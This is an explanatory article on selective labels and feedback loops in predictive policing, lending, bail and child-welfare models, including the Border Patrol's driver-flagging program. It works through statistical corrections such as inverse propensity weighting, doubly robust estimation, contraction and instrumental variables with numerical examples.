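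Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland without police data by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the rest of the city.

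They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both.

That disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime in each square the algorithm flagged, and they added the extra crimes to the algorithm's data. The gap in predicted crime between flagged and unflagged squares was larger than in the run without the extra crimes.

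The 20% figure is an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime where they go, but it doesn't show how much more they find. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that later analyzed PredPol's targeting, noted that the Oakland study did not use predictions the company had issued.

The estimates also place drug use where people live, which might not be where they commit drug offenses. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, argues in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that residence is a reasonable stand-in because about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on these estimates, because the algorithm would make even representative data unrepresentative. That is correct, provided that patrols find extra crime.

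### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically when such a loop keeps sending police to the same area regardless of its actual crime rate. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of balls in two colors, one for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that color. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. The mix of colors represents what the department believes about where crime happens.

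If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run mix is random rather than half and half, with a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely.

If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all their time in the 11% area. Let s be that area's current share of the balls. The officer goes there with probability s, so its expected share of new balls is

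0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)).

This is larger than s unless s is 0 or 1. At s = 50% it is 52.4%, and at s = 90% it is 90.8%. The area keeps gaining until it has everything, even though it has only slightly more crime.

Residents also report crimes, and they do so whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the long-run mix when the department combines residents' reports with crimes that officers discover. For the same two areas, it gives:

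| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 11% area |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

The last row is correct by their standard, which is that an area's share of police should match its share of crime. Even a small weight on reports prevents a complete runaway, but some error remains unless the department ignores what officers discover. The error is also larger when crime rates differ more, which is when prediction would be most useful.

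The formula assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs. Lum and Isaac note that reporting depends partly on how much a community trusts the police. There is also usually no victim to report that someone is carrying contraband, so a model of contraband would probably be near the top of the table.

### The proposed fix, and why searches are different

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often they patrol each area. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, they would discard 90% of the incidents from the first and 10% of those from the second. With equal crime rates, both areas then add the same number of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. This is a variant of a method that the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to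 sample some people than others.

A test of the fix on the Oakland data used an urn that started with 609 balls for the area with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the area with the second most. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. Using discovered crimes only, the urn sent every patrol there. With the fix, the first area's share approached 56.7%.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol's algorithm, training it each day on the previous 180 days. Over 300 simulated years, its predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle on the correct rates. With the fix, the predictions were still noisy but centered on the correct rates. The fix changes only the input data, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's software. They warn that it may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't track the true rates, for example if officers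 look harder for crime in one area than the other.

The runaway feedback comes from counting crimes without dividing by the number of patrols. A contraband model trained on searched people already accounts for the number of searches, because it estimates finds per search. Doubling the searches of a group does not by itself raise the group's score, but it would if the label were arrests or "searched and contraband found".

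Discarding records can't solve a search model's remaining problem, which is the group below the threshold. If the threshold is strict, that group gets no searches, so there is nothing to reweight. By contrast, in another test the urn started with 609 balls for the busiest Oakland area and 7 for a quiet one, so the quiet area still got about 1% of the first patrols.

### Retraining when people respond to the model

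A deployed model may also change the people it scores, for instance when a loan helps someone build a credit history. Researchers call this performative prediction. Earlier work showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people don't react too strongly, but it assumed that developers see everyone's outcome.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) showed that the guarantee fails if developers see outcomes only for people the model accepts. Its counterexample works even if people don't react to the model. In this example, all of a lender's applicants would repay, and the only recorded feature is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model multiplies this feature by a nonnegative number θ, and the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.

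If everyone's outcome is recorded, the best available θ is 0, which gives all applicants the same score. But if θ starts above 0, the lender approves only the 10% with a positive feature. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to the largest allowed value. The model then gives the other 90% the lowest possible chance of repayment, although they would all repay.

The model is deliberately crude and can't rate one type of applicant as reliable without rating the other as unreliable. A model with a separate estimate for each type would avoid this mistake, but it would have no data on the 90%.

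Valdrighi and colleagues address this problem by training against roughly the worst case in a range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants. They narrow the range by assuming that people with similar features repay at similar rates. In simulations based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to roughly 16% to 24%. Their model ended up closer to one trained on every outcome than any competing method did. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did no better than retraining on accepted applicants alone.

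The remedy depends on knowing how quickly repayment can change between similar applicants. The main experiment assumed that the lender knew this, but Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a strict threshold can't learn it from the applicants it accepted.

### A fairness measure that always reads zero

Feedback loops can also hide unfairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, May 2026) points out that if a lender checks for equal opportunity (the same chance of approval for creditworthy applicants in each group) only among people it approved, the measured gap is always zero. The approval rate in that check is 100% for both groups, so the lender could retrain for years without detecting a problem.

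In a simulation of lending, applicants' credit scores rose when they repaid and fell when they defaulted. Four existing algorithms, which saw outcomes only for accepted applicants, ended with true gaps between the groups of 0.30 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the four had been designed to limit such gaps or other constraint violations.

SELLF, an algorithm by Valdrighi and colleagues, predicts the missing outcomes and penalizes the lender for rejecting people too different from those it has accepted. It cut the gap to 0.03, but its total reward was about 23% lower than that of the four. An algorithm with access to every outcome had a gap of 0.05 and an even lower reward.

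SELLF was less successful in a simulation of school admissions, where its gap of 0.12 matched that of the algorithm with full information but missed the target of 0.05. Its guarantee also requires overlap, meaning that every applicant has some chance of approval. A version that broke this condition by rejecting everyone with less than a 25% chance of approval still reached a gap of 0.05 in the lending simulation.

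### Accuracy that rises while recall collapses

In reject inference, lenders often assign likely outcomes to rejected applicants. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, studied what happens when a lender repeatedly retrains a model on these inferred labels. According to *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), they found that accuracy can rise while recall collapses. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, while recall is the share of target cases, such as defaults, that the model identifies.

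The two can diverge, as they do in records from a German bank that *The price of a weak shadow variable* also analyzes. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those it accepted defaulted. A model that predicts that every borrower will repay would have 95.8% accuracy and zero recall on these records. Retraining can push a model toward that prediction, because a lender that screens out more of the risky applicants sees fewer defaults among those it accepts. If the inferred labels come from the model's own predictions, its score is also inflated, because those predictions are being compared with themselves.

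Scarone and Baeza-Yates also let the lender approve some applicants it would have rejected. This looked like a bad idea when judged by accuracy, but it improved the quality of the lender's rejections. Approving 2% to 5% of the would-be rejections was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. The results held for two learning methods and three real datasets.

Credit scores can also cause the defaults they predict. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) compared consumers just on either side of a 14-day cutoff that affects how many credit inquiries count toward the score. One additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative marks on their records, but had no effect on default among those with clean records.

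Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in the second group is self-fulfilling. They add that a company judged on how well its scores separate defaulters from everyone else has no reason to prevent this, because the defaults it causes make its scores look more accurate.

### The Border Patrol's flagged drivers

The US Border Patrol uses an algorithm to pick out drivers for a possible stop. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a network of license plate readers that records where vehicles go. The algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route looks suspicious. Agents may then tip off local police, who find a traffic violation to justify a stop. Officers call these "whisper" stops. Drivers have attracted suspicion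 by using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region.

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units also analyze financial data to choose drivers. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, calls them Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that 404 Media identified teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors, and that CBP would not say whether any of the other 18 sectors has one. The privacy organization EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* says CBP won't disclose how the units got the data.

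Little is public about how the algorithm works. CBP told Congress that the plate system matches images against lists of wanted vehicles to help identify travel patterns that indicate illegal activity. A former official told Tau and Burke that the agency had worked on pattern recognition with other police forces in Southern California about a decade earlier. Over time, the agency learned to find "abnormal" routes by sifting through plate data. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. The plate system has no privacy impact assessment of its own, according to Biometric Update's *Border Patrol’s monitoring of US drivers raises privacy concerns*. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reported that after the AP's investigation, Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency asking for details.

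Nobody outside the government appears to know whether search results feed back into the system. The descriptions suggest that it looks for unusual travel and may not train on contraband outcomes. If so, its training data has no selective labels, but it also can't learn from fruitless searches. If the results do feed back, the system could learn that some of the routes it flags are harmless. It would learn nothing about smugglers who travel like commuters, because it would never flag their cars.

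Some feedback passes through the agents themselves. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the California program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizures based on plate patterns alone. After a fruitless search of a driver whom the Border Patrol had flagged, a Texas deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These recollections come from different places and may not cover the same kinds of stops. Even an accurate hit rate for flagged drivers would not show how often other drivers carry contraband.

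The choice of label would matter too. Police in Texas searched a delivery driver's truck after a Border Patrol tip. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors never brought criminal charges. A system that counted arrests as successes would record this stop as a good prediction.

Whisper stops can also distort the records of the local police who carry them out. In Montana, an officer could give an obstructed license plate as the reason for stopping Kyle Olson, although a Border Patrol analysis of financial data had prompted the stop. The deputy in the Texas case testified that his reports usually say "subsequent to prior knowledge" when another agency has sent a tip. The tip would therefore influence who was searched without being recorded in the local file of stops and searches. A model trained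 on that file would attribute the search results to what the officer recorded, such as the time, the road and the traffic violation.

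## Reweighting and imputation when the record explains the search

In a whisper stop, the local file leaves out the tip that led to the search. If a department instead records everything that moves its officers to search someone, statisticians can correct for selective labels by weighting the searched people, imputing (filling in) the missing outcomes, or both. These methods all need the two assumptions from the thousand stops, that outcomes are missing at random and that there is overlap.

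In that example, recording the suspicious sign removed the overlap because the officer searched everyone with the sign and no one without it. Real officers are less consistent. Suppose they search 90% of the 200 people with the sign and 10% of the 800 without it, and that their choice within each group depends on things unrelated to contraband, such as how busy the shift is.

| | Stopped | Searched | Contraband found | Weight per search | Weighted finds |
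| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | 200 | 180 | 72 | 1.11 | 80 |
| No sign | 800 | 80 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 260 | 76 | | 120 |

The raw hit rate is 76 in 260, or 29%, but the true rate is 12%. People with the sign make up 20% of the stops but 69% of the searches.

### Weighting the searches

Inverse propensity weighting lets each searched person stand in for similar people whom officers let go. The propensity is the chance of a search given the recorded features, e(x) = P(S=1 | X=x). An analyst estimates it from all n stops, divides each find by the propensity of the person searched, and averages over everyone:

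(1/n) × Σ SᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ)

Unsearched people add zero to the sum. In the example, the sum is 72/0.9 + 4/0.1 = 120 finds per 1,000 stops, which matches the true rate of 12%. Each find on someone without the sign counts as ten because officers searched one in ten such people.

Reweighting works because, among people with features x, officers search a share e(x) and find contraband on a share E[Y | x, S=1] of those searched. Dividing by e(x) cancels the first share and leaves E[Y | x, S=1], which equals the true rate, E[Y | x], if outcomes are missing at random.

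The search propensity is easier to learn than the contraband rate because the file shows whether officers searched in every recorded stop. But the file must also include the people they did not search. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug safety models, treats this as a separate condition. California's records do not meet it for consensual encounters, because they leave out those in which officers did not search.

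A model that has the sign among its features doesn't need the weights, because it can learn the 40% and 5% rates from searched people alone. Weights matter if the model has to work without the sign, for instance because it scores people before an officer has looked at them closely. They also correct the evaluation on held-out data. Among the 260 searched people, a model that predicts 40% for everyone has a lower average squared error than one that predicts 12% (0.218 against 0.237). With weights, the errors become 0.184 and 0.106, the same as for all 1,000 people, so the 12% model correctly has the lower error.

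### Imputing the missing outcomes

Imputation starts from the outcome instead of the search. The analyst trains a model m(x) of the contraband rate among searched people with features x, applies it to everyone, and averages the predictions:

(1/n) × Σ m(Xᵢ)

The outcome model estimates carrier rates of 40% (72 of 180) and 5% (4 of 80) for the two groups. Applied to all 1,000 people, it predicts 80 + 40 = 120 carriers, or 12% again. Reweighting and imputation agree because the example has only two kinds of people. With hundreds of features, the propensity model and the outcome model both have to generalize from sparse data, and they can go wrong in different ways.

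Imputed outcomes can also serve as training data. The algorithm in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* trains a model on tested patients, uses it to estimate each untested patient's probability of disease, retrains on the test results and these probabilities, and repeats until the predictions stabilize. During retraining, it also lowers the estimates for untested patients whom doctors would probably have tested. This adjustment offsets uneven testing but adds no new evidence, since an untested patient's record is negative whether or not the patient is ill.

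In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of patients, the algorithm typically reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a random sick patient above a random healthy one) of 0.787. Counting untested patients as healthy gave 0.657. Training on tested patients alone gave a higher AUC, 0.815, but a larger worst-case gap in ranking accuracy between groups (0.083 against 0.060). On hospital records of 5,301 patients, with simulated testing decisions, the algorithm's AUC was 0.620, higher than that of every alternative and close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every patient's outcome.

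### The doubly robust combination

Doubly robust estimation begins with the imputed outcomes and uses the weighted searches to correct them:

(1/n) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + (Sᵢ / e(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) ]

The last bracket is the outcome model's error on a searched person. The weighted errors estimate the model's error across everyone, and adding them corrects for it.

Suppose the outcome model ignores the sign and predicts a 20% chance of carrying for everyone, or 200 carriers in total. Among the 180 searched people with the sign, it predicts 36 finds and officers make 72. Weighting raises this excess of 36 to 40. Among the 80 searched people without the sign, it predicts 16 finds and officers make 4. Weighting raises this shortfall of 12 to 120. The corrected total is 200 + 40 − 120 = 120. The table also includes the opposite mistake, a propensity model that ignores the sign and gives everyone a 26%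 chance of being searched.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Imputation | Weighting | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Right | Wrong | 12% | 29% | 12% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20% | 29% | 29% |

The combination needs only one of its two models to be good. If both are bad, it can do worse than imputation alone, as in the last row. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) looks for estimators that stay safe in that case.

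Combining the two models also helps when both are a little wrong, as they usually are in practice. Ulichney and Coston show that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. Suppose the analyst estimates a propensity of 12.5% instead of 10%, and a contraband rate of 7% instead of 5%, for the 800 people without the sign. The true number of carriers among them is 40. Imputation gives 56 and weighting gives 32, while the combination gives 56 + (4 − 5.6)/0.125, or about 43.

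### A test on randomly approved loans

Few studies can check these corrections, because that requires outcomes for people the decision-maker would normally have turned away. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such outcomes from Monedo, an online lender that approved some loans at random. Monedo had automated its decisions, so the record probably did explain most of them.

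None of the corrections improved the model much. Trained on accepted applicants, it reached an AUC of 0.798 on the random loans, and the best version of weighting raised this to 0.804. Counting all rejected applicants as defaulters lowered it to 0.668. The researchers' own method, which imputes outcomes for only a selected part of the rejected applicants, did best at 0.817. The small gains fit the theory, since a flexible model with the features that drove the decisions leaves little to correct.

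Testing a model was harder. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's average squared error on the random loans, they were typically off by 0.031 if they ignored rejected applicants, 0.035 with weighting and 0.051 with the doubly robust method. They attribute this to the large number of features and the difficulty of predicting losses on loans the lender never made. They got within 0.007 by using an existing score to give each rejected applicant a probability of default, drawing outcomes at random many times, and averaging the results. This method is also a form of imputation, and it depends on how good the existing score is.

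### When the decision changes the outcome

A child-welfare investigation, unlike a search, may prevent the harm that a model is meant to predict. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model trained on observed outcomes will rate the families who benefited from investigation as low-risk. Someone who uses the model to decide whom to help would then stop helping those families.

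Their alternative, counterfactual risk assessment, predicts Y⁰, the outcome a person would have under a baseline decision, usually to do nothing. If the record explains who got help, and everyone had some chance of not getting it, then

E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y | X, no intervention].

Developers can therefore train a model on the people the agency left alone and test it on everyone with the doubly robust formula, using each person's probability of being left alone. The choice of outcome can matter a great deal. In the study's simulation, 17% of people had the bad outcome, but 40% would have had it without treatment.

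Coston and colleagues applied this to over 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. Their outcome was whether someone reported the family again within six months, which the county knows whether or not it investigated. The conventional model did better on a standard test against recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model did better on the doubly robust test.

Nobody knows the true Y⁰ for the investigated families, so the researchers tested both models against outside evidence, namely which investigated children the county later placed outside the home. The counterfactual model predicted placement with an AUC of 0.62, and the conventional model with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. If each model picked half of all calls for investigation, about the county's actual rate, the counterfactual model would catch 73% of the placement cases and the conventional model about half.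 The conventional model also classified more cases as high-risk among the calls that workers had screened out than among families who later received services or had a child placed.

There is good evidence that the conventional model was misleading, but weaker evidence that the counterfactual model is accurate, because the same agency decides on placement. The method also assumes that the file records everything that influenced the call workers' decisions. That is more plausible here than in most police data, since the file has over 1,000 features, including the workers' own ratings of risk and danger.

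Fairness adjustments can go wrong in the same way as the models. In the simulation, scores for people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment were too low by 0.50 on average in both groups. After an adjustment that equalized error rates on recorded outcomes, these scores were too low by 0.58 in the group treated more often and 0.64 in the other, so the group treated less often was now more likely to be overlooked.

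### The triage score

Counterfactual risk assessment covers only what happens if nobody intervenes. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, argue that a judge also needs to know what the intervention would do. (Over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk scores in pretrial decisions, by a 2019 estimate that Liu and colleagues cite.) They sort defendants by what would happen under each of two decisions:

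| | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested after cash bail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A triage score gives the probability that a person belongs to each type, and the user attaches a value to each decision for each type. These probabilities are hard to estimate because nobody sees the outcomes of both decisions for the same person. Suppose that 30% of a group would be rearrested if released and 20% after cash bail. The group could contain 10% preventable and no backlash cases, or 30% preventable and 20% backlash cases, and the data would look the same either way.

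Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring values to be additive, so that each is the sum of one amount for the outcome that occurs and another for the outcome that would have occurred. Average value then depends only on the 30% and the 20%, which the corrections above can estimate. But a user can't attach a penalty specific to backlash cases.

Suppose a rearrest counts as a loss of 1 and imposing cash bail as a loss of 0.2. The average loss from release is then 0.30. Using an ordinary risk score in effect assigns bail a loss of 0.2 whatever happens next, so bail looks better. But 20% of defendants would be rearrested even with bail, and counting them raises bail's average loss to 0.40, so release looks better.

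The study applies the framework to a randomized trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial risk score, in about half of the cases. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, so it would be hard to find a record that better explains the decisions. The files include the arresting officer's sworn account, and the researchers used a language model to turn its text into features.

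Judges required cash bail against the score's recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases when they had not seen the score, and in 46.1% when they had. Whether the score improved decisions depended on how outcomes were weighted. Decisions made with the score looked better as more weight was given to the harm of bail, and some conclusions changed when rearrests after bail were also counted. The study compares ways of making decisions and does not build a triage score for courts to use.

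### People whom officers never search

In the recorded-sign example, if officers search only 1% of the people without the sign, they make 8 searches, and each carrier they find counts as 100. About two-thirds of the time they find none, and the estimate for everyone is 8% (taking the 80 carriers with the sign as known). If they find one, which happens 28% of the time, the estimate is 18%. The average over many repetitions is the correct 12%, but no single estimate is close to it. Analysts often cap the weights, as Kallus and Zhou did at 10. That cap would make the estimate vary less here, but its average would be about 8.4%.

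If officers search none of the 800 people without the sign, the weight for those people would be one divided by zero, so the analyst has to leave them out. The estimated rate is then 8% if the analyst divides by all 1,000 stops, or 40% if the analyst divides by the 200 people whom the searches represent. Imputation still produces an estimate, but it does so by applying what the model learned about people with the sign to people without it. The doubly robust method can't correct that estimate because it has no searches of people without the sign.

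De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels normally leave some kinds of cases with no labels at all, even if the file contains everything the decision-maker saw. The decision-maker is trying to predict the same outcome as the model, so the cases that look easiest to decide never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there is no record of what such defendants do when free.

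In Rambachan and Roth's model of policing, officers search strictly by a threshold. If a file recorded everything they saw, the search rate for each kind of person would be 0% or 100%. Outcomes in the model could be missing at random with full overlap only if officers searched everybody. Weighting therefore relies on officers' decisions varying somewhat arbitrarily, for reasons unrelated to contraband.

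Richer records make the overlap between searched and unsearched people worse. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that each added feature makes it more plausible that the record explains the decision, but also makes the decision easier to predict, which pushes propensities toward 0 and 1. They prove that if propensities stay within fixed limits while the number of features grows, the two groups must look almost identical on the average feature, unless the features are strongly correlated. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong requirement, and searched drivers seldom look like the average driver.

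De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' prediction as the outcome when the estimated chance of a label is below 5%, and weighting the remaining cases. In the thousand stops, this method would label the 800 people without the sign as carrying nothing and estimate a rate of 8%, which is closer to 12% than the raw 40% is.

The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, which may not hold if officers share a stereotype about who is harmless. Experts may also agree for reasons unrelated to the label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which extends the idea to data where only one expert judged each case, notes that a history of substance abuse might always prompt a home visit even when placement is unlikely.

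### When the file omits the reason

If the sign is again missing from the record, officers make the same 260 searches and 76 finds, but the file shows 1,000 people with identical features. The propensity is 26% for everyone, so weighting gives 76/0.26 = 292 carriers, or 29%. Imputation assigns everyone the 29% hit rate. The doubly robust method starts from 29% and adds no correction, because the average error among the people searched is zero. All three methods reproduce the raw hit rate, and their agreement may be mistaken for confirmation.

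Methods that rely on the same assumption can all fail when it is false. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested several ways of combining a few known outcomes with a model's predictions for the rest. When the researchers made expensive homes in a housing dataset two, five or ten times as likely to have a known price, none of the methods remained valid. In search data, the chance of a label also depends on the outcome itself whenever officers notice something that the record lacks.

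According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, outcomes are missing at random if decisions work like a lottery whose odds depend only on recorded features, but this assumption can fail when decision-makers use "soft information" such as interviews or free text. Police departments have some of that text in officers' narratives, which they could analyze as the Utah researchers analyzed the sworn accounts. However, the Utah accounts existed before the judge decided, whereas an officer may write the narrative after the search, already knowing what it found.

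## Using differences between officers or judges

If the file omits the reason for a decision, reweighting recorded features can't recover it, but an analyst can use disagreement between decision-makers. If judges get cases at random, a strict judge and a lenient judge see the same mix of defendants, including the same mix of unrecorded traits. The lenient judge releases some of the kinds of people the strict judge jails, so the analyst can use the lenient judge's records to see what such people do when free, without knowing what either judge noticed.

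### Contraction

Contraction, the method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed for bail, tests a model on the caseload of the most lenient judge. It "contracts" the set of people that judge released by removing those the model would jail. It can't add people the judge jailed, because nobody knows what they would have done if released.

Suppose a court assigns cases at random and each judge hears 1,000 defendants. Judge P releases 700 of them, and 120 of those miss a court date. Judge Q, the most lenient, releases 900, and 180 miss a date. To test a model at P's release rate of 70%, an analyst would:

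1. Take Q's 900 released defendants and rank them by the model's predicted risk.
2. Work out how many more people the model must jail. A 70% release rate means 300 in jail, and Q already jailed 100, so the model must jail 200.
3. Remove the 200 released defendants with the highest predicted risk.
4. Count the missed dates among the remaining 700 and divide by all 1,000 defendants.

If 90 of the 200 people removed had missed a date, 90 missed dates remain, a failure rate of 9% compared with Judge P's 12%. The caseloads are comparable and both rules jail 300 people, so P could have prevented more missed dates by jailing a different 300.

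The 9% reflects the decisions of both Q and the model, because Q jailed 100 people before the model chose anyone. Suppose the model, deciding alone, would have jailed only 60 of them. It would release 40 people whose behavior nobody observed, and jail 40 others in their place. Contraction therefore works best when the lenient judge jails few people and the model agrees with most of those decisions. It can't test a release rate above Q's 90%, and its estimates are noisy if Q heard few cases.

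*The Selective Labels Problem* tested the method on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025), other researchers later extended the method to immigration detention, where release rates differ between prisons that receive similar detainees.

### Two officers

In policing, the officer who searches the most people has the most recorded outcomes, so she corresponds to the lenient judge. Suppose officers A and B each make 1,000 comparable stops. A searches 600 people. B searches 200 and finds contraband on 40. A model ranks the 600 people A searched by risk, and 50 of the 200 it ranks highest had contraband.

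If the stops are comparable, a department could do better than B with the same number of searches. It could let A pick out 600 people and then search only the 200 whom the model ranks highest, which gives a hit rate of 25%, compared with B's 20%. But the difference of 10 finds has a standard error of about 8, so this is weak evidence. The same percentages in ten times as many stops would be convincing.

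Even then, the comparison wouldn't show that the model can replace the officers. A chose her 600 people partly on information the model doesn't have. Given all 1,000 stops, the model might pick 140 people whom A searched and 60 whom she let go. If 35 of the 140 have contraband, the model's total could be anywhere from 35 to 95, because nobody searched the other 60. If A had good reasons for letting the 60 go and only 5% of them are carrying contraband, the model finds 38, fewer than B found. The comparison also can't test a rule that searches more than 600 people, and it gives no contraband rate for the 400 whom A never searched.

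Researchers in Helsinki tried to get around these limits by filling in the missing outcomes with a causal model, which includes an unrecorded risk factor and a separate level of leniency for each judge. If a judge jails someone whose recorded features look harmless, the model assigns that person a higher risk than the record alone would suggest, because the judge probably saw a warning sign. If the record already looks bad, the decision to jail adds little information about the unrecorded factor. In tests on real and synthetic data, this approach evaluated decisions more accurately than earlier methods. It depends on judges responding sensibly to what they see, and on the equations that link the unrecorded factor to decisions and outcomes.

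### Judges against an algorithm in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Their data cover 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whom judges could release or jail before trial. Judges released 73.6%. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. They call this outcome "crime" for short, and chose it because New York law required judges to consider only flight risk.

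They then simulated what would happen if the model made the decisions. It would have cut crime by up to 24.7% at the judges' release rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no change in crime. Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and they found that an algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

These two headline figures come from a simulation, not from contraction. A model that decides every case itself will release some people whom judges jailed, and the team filled in those people's outcomes by assuming the outcomes were missing at random. If judges jailed people partly because of real warning signs they saw in the courtroom, the simulated gains are too large.

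The team therefore also ran contraction. Starting from the caseloads of the most lenient fifth of judges, they compared the model's additional jailings with those of stricter judges, and the model chose better. This is stronger evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes, but it concerns only the choice of whom else to jail. It can't confirm the 41.9% figure, which depends on releasing people whom even lenient judges kept in jail.

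Later work supports the finding about mistakes more than the promise of large gains. Using a test that doesn't assume outcomes are missing at random, Rambachan found that at least 20% of the judges he studied in New York City made systematic prediction mistakes. However, a simulation in which the model decides alone is a poor guide to what happens when judges can overrule it. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) cites several studies of people using algorithms to make decisions, which together found mixed effects on accuracy and racial disparities.

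### Training a model on disagreement

Contraction evaluates a model that somebody has already built. Chen and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to train one. They treat the decision-maker's identity, Z, as an instrumental variable, the economists' term for something that affects who gets a treatment but has no other link to the outcome. For searches, Z is the officer who made the stop. It is a valid instrument under three conditions:

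- Officers search people with the same recorded features at different rates.
- Among stops with the same recorded features, which officer makes the stop is unrelated to whether the person carries contraband and to the unrecorded information.
- The officer affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether to search.

Under one further condition, the contraband rate for everyone with features x is

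P(Y=1 | x) = Cov(S·Y, Z | x) / Cov(S, Z | x),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. With two officers, this is the difference in finds per stop divided by the difference in search rates. If A finds contraband on 96 of her 600 people, the estimate is (96 − 40) / (600 − 200), or 14%.

If A searches everyone B would have searched, that figure is the hit rate on A's 400 additional searches. It equals the hit rate for the whole population only if the people in those searches resemble that population. The table compares two versions of A with the same B. Some people show a suspicious sign that isn't recorded in the file.

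| | Stopped | Rate of carrying | B searches | A searches, first version | A searches, second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | 200 | 30% | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| No sign | 800 | 10% | 100 | 420 | 500 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 14% | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Contraband found | | | 40 | 96 | 80 |
| Estimated rate for everyone | | | | 14% | 10% |

In the first version, A searches both kinds of people 40 percentage points more often than B does, and the formula gives the true rate. In the second, all her extra searches are of people without the sign, so the formula gives their rate of 10%.

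The further condition, called "no unmeasured common effect modifiers", is that among people with the same recorded features, the difference between officers' search rates must be uncorrelated with risk. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula holds if and only if this is true. The condition is met if the file contains everything that predicts contraband, or if the unrecorded things that sway officers are unrelated to the unrecorded things that predict it. It is also met if every officer reacts to unrecorded information in the same way and their search rates differ only by a constant amount, as in the first version of A.

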